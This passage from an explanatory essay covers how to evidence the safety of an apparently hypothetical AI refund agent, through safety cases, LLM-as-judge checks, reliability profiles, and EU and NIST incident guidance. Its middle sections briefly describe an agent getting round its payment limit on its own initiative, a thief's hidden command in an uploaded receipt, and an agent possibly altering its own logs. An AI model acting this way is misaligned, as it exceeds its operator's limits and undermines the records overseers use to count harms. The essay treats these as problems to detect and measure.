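Lin and colleagues designed their contract for comparisons, but the directors' question is about one system. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often answer that kind of question with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. They divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate.

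The shop's main claim might be that the agent, working without a clerk, causes no more than 20 harmful payments per million requests. In the first month, customers and the bank reported 10 harmful payments in 1,000,000 requests. If such payments occur independently, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate of up to about 17 per million, so the claim appears to hold.

One possible defeater is that half of all harmful payments go unreported. The upper limit would then be about 34 per million, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. The shop could check this by contacting the account holders behind a sample of unusual payments. Another defeater is that thieves may change their behaviour. They did so in the second month of the example, and harmful payments rose to 60. The first month's evidence was accurate, but the argument depended on the next month being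 similar.

An outsider, or a colleague rewarded for finding problems, is more likely to find a safety case's defeaters than the people who wrote it, because the writers have already convinced themselves. If nobody can rule out a defeater, the shop should narrow the claim or add a safeguard, such as a limit on the value of payments.

In this argument, confidence scores that discriminate well in live use can support the premise that the shop sends doubtful requests to a clerk before paying. A consistency rate can support the premise that a test result will hold the next time a customer makes a similar request. A prevented-harm count can support the premise that the filter works, if it comes with an estimate of the share of attempts caught. None of the three numbers can support the premise that the remaining harm is rare enough.

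*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and Habli, 2025) considers language models that process text in safety-critical work, such as prioritising patients from referral letters or scheduling crews' access to a nuclear site. It proposes basing the safety argument on checkpoints where other models judge the output. These judges would use a weighted set of metrics, treat errors as more or less severe depending on the context, and call in a person when they disagree too much. Using disagreement this way is sensible, but experiments with exam and finance questions found that different models often share the same wrong answer, and in those cases the judges would not call anyone. The safety case would therefore need separate evidence that serious errors usually make the judges disagree.

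### Minimum data for each number

The table lists what a reader needs alongside each figure. Each sample must also be large enough to support the claim, which can mean millions of cases for rare and serious harms.

| Number | Minimum accompanying data | Claim then supported | Claim still unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How the operator obtained it; share of cases it covers; success rate, calibration and AUROC for each type of request, on cases not used for tuning; number of failures above the threshold for action | Requests with this score succeed about this often under present conditions | The remaining failures are harmless |
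| Consistency rate | What the tester repeated or reworded; number of attempts; randomness setting; success rate; worst result for any group of wordings | The agent usually behaves the same way on requests like these | The behaviour is correct or safe |
| Prevented-harm count | Definition of a block and treatment of retries; exposure; precision; share of planted cases caught; follow-up of a sample of blocks; the counterfactual; known harms that got through | The filter prevented roughly this many harms compared with the stated alternative | The harm that remains is rare enough |

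When people or models judge the cases, readers also need to know how much the judges agree beyond chance. One common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 when the result decides whether a system may be deployed. These thresholds are judgements about how much error is tolerable.

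### The refund agent's report, rewritten

With this information, the shop could replace its one-line summary with a short report. The added figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

> The agent handled 1,000,000 refund requests this month without a clerk's approval. Clerks checked a random 2,000 decisions and found 1,900 correct, a success rate of 95% (95% range 94% to 96%). The agent reported 95% confidence on every request, which matches its success rate but does not help staff find mistakes. It gave the same decision every time staff repeated or reworded a test request, but on about 5% of request types, mainly those involving gift cards, that decision was always wrong. Clerks will handle these types from next month. Staff investigated a random 200 of the 1,899 actions the filter blocked. They judged 94 of these blocks correct and found that 10 had prevented harm, which implies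 about 95 prevented harms in total (range 46 to 171) compared with having no filter. The filter also caught 270 of 300 planted frauds. Customers and the bank reported 10 harmful payments, which cost £1,400 in total. The shop had set a limit of 20 before the month began. It does not know how many harmful payments went unreported or how well the filter would catch new kinds of fraud. These figures apply only to the current model, tools and filter.

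The directors can now see that routing gift-card requests to clerks would remove most known errors. The last paragraph matters most to their decision, and it contains none of the three original figures.

### Rules and guidance

No law or official guidance yet calls for all of this. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating a published accuracy figure. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Providers will have to declare the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary refund agent would probably not be covered.

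A duty to name the metric is useful because it lets buyers ask whether the metric suits their purpose. But the article doesn't specify which metric to use or what level is high enough. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) object that the Act classifies uses and regulates processes without measuring how reliably a deployed agent operates.

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on counting incidents. Its title refers to "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports, the agencies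 wrote the ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially before release and with reduced safeguards.

The guidance defines a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker as well as those directed by the operator. If the refund agent pays a stranger because a thief hid a command in an uploaded receipt, the theft is not a control incident. If the agent gets round the payment limit on its own initiative to close a complaint faster, that probably is one. The distinction is useful because the two failures may need different investigations, but it means a shop could truthfully report no control incidents in a month when thieves had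 tricked its agent hundreds of times.

The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Some of the filter's blocks would probably qualify. Operators are asked to keep records of rejected actions where an investigation needs them, and those records would also let someone check a count of blocks.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of attacks that use hidden instructions. It also recommends relying on logs kept by the systems an agent acts on, because an agent may be able to alter its own. For the shop, this would mean checking the agent's record of each payment against the bank's. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sound for anyone who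 wants to count harms independently of the agent.

Even with the definition and the records, two companies' counts would be comparable only if both described their incidents in the same way. Eurasia Review suggests a standard record that covers the original task and tools, what the agent did beyond its task, the evidence, how the operator detected and contained the event, any effect on others, and the conditions for restarting. NIST plans further work on reporting and information sharing, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

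### Reliability profiles in finance

The most detailed of the new proposals is a working draft by Hsu and colleagues, dated September 2026 and connected with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Hsu formerly headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator. The draft is partly intended to fill a gap left in April 2026, when federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk.

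Each agent's profile would make a claim limited in four ways: how independently the agent works, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. A refund agent's profile might state that the agent pays refunds without approval, serves established customers in one country, refunds only the original payment card, and has a filter on every payment. The claim lapses if the agent operates outside any of these limits. In the draft's two worked examples, it also lapses after one month or any material change to the model, tools or controls.

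Hsu and colleagues include measures related to all three of the shop's numbers among the results to report: the accuracy of confidence scores where someone can measure it, consistency across equivalent inputs, and the prohibited actions that an agent attempted and its controls blocked. They keep the results separate instead of averaging them. They also want minimum acceptable results, called floors, set before testing begins. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however well it performs on average. For an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, one floor is that it invents no facts in its drafts.

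The draft grades the evidence as well as the agent. At the first level, the institution compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At the second, it tests the agent itself, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. An institution can reach different levels for the four limits on the claim, but the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an independent assessor has tested the agent's permitted actions but nobody has tested its controls, the headline level is still the first.

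If an agent is supposed to need a person's approval for each important action but the logs show people accepting everything by reflex, the profile rates the agent as more independent than its settings suggest. The draft recommends occasionally showing reviewers a harmless but incorrect proposal, with the action blocked in advance, to see whether they notice. The shop's directors would want this test before concluding that adding a clerk would make refunds safer.

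Hsu and colleagues don't specify how many times to repeat each test, and a floor based on too few runs can be weak. If an agent makes no prohibited attempt in 100 independent runs, its true rate of such attempts could still be as high as 3%. Nobody has yet shown that profiles predict real incidents, which their draft lists as a question for research. Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and that a profile describes an agent at one moment while the agent and its surroundings keep changing.

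### Whether to publish imperfect figures now

Few operators could fill in every cell of the table today. One response is to publish what they have and improve it over time. Requiring complete evidence first might leave the public with no figures, and an imperfect figure can still show a trend if its errors stay roughly constant. If customers report half of all harmful payments every month, a doubling of reports means harmful payments have doubled. Publication also gives critics a definition to dispute. Hsu and colleagues expect that profiles in a common format would let supervisors follow trends and spot unusual institutions, and they want the self-reported level to be cheap enough for a bank to cover every agent it runs.

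The opposing view is that companies use published numbers to justify launching systems too early. Caban observes that benchmark scores already support deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of compliance. A reassuring figure can persuade directors or customers months before anyone finds its flaws, and other people are harmed in the meantime. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that testing mainly for known risks can create unwarranted confidence. Even the profiles give sceptics some grounds for concern, because one of their stated purposes is to speed up the adoption of agents. The errors in a figure may also change once a company's sales depend on it.

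Much of this dispute depends on what operators would do without the figures. Publishing weak evidence makes early deployment more likely if operators would otherwise wait, but it at least gives outsiders something to examine if they would launch anyway. Which of these they would do probably varies between industries, and it is hard to study because nobody can see what a company would have launched under the opposite publication policy.

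Independent access to the data would help with the concerns of both those who want early publication and the sceptics. An outside assessor can help the first group by checking whether a trend reflects a change in harm or only a change in detection. Because the assessor has no stake in the launch, they can also address the sceptics' concerns by looking for evidence that undermines the safety claim, for example in a random sample of the requests that the filter allowed. The assessor needs to see more than the cases the operator selects, since they can't estimate what the filter missed from those cases alone.

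Defining the measure in advance makes this month's figure comparable with last month's, and setting its limit in advance means that a figure can count against deployment as well as for it. Because the shop set its limit at 20 harmful payments before the first month, the 60 in the second month are a clear failure, and the directors would have to restrict the agent or explain why they had not. If the shop could choose its standard afterwards, it might instead report that 99.994% of requests caused no harmful payment.

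These measures would not end the disagreement. Independent assessment costs money, and Eurasia Review warns that a standard only the largest laboratories can meet would leave smaller teams less able to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests common templates and shared testing facilities. Sceptics could also argue that customers will ignore a "self-reported" label and remember only the number.

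A workable compromise is to publish imperfect figures for monitoring, but ignore them when deciding whether to deploy until the operator has set a limit and an outsider has checked the data. Operators should apply this more strictly when the harm can't be undone. A shop can repay a customer who loses money, so it can reasonably learn from rough figures while its agent is running. A hospital can't undo a patient's death after a wrong decision, so it should have the outside check done before deployment.
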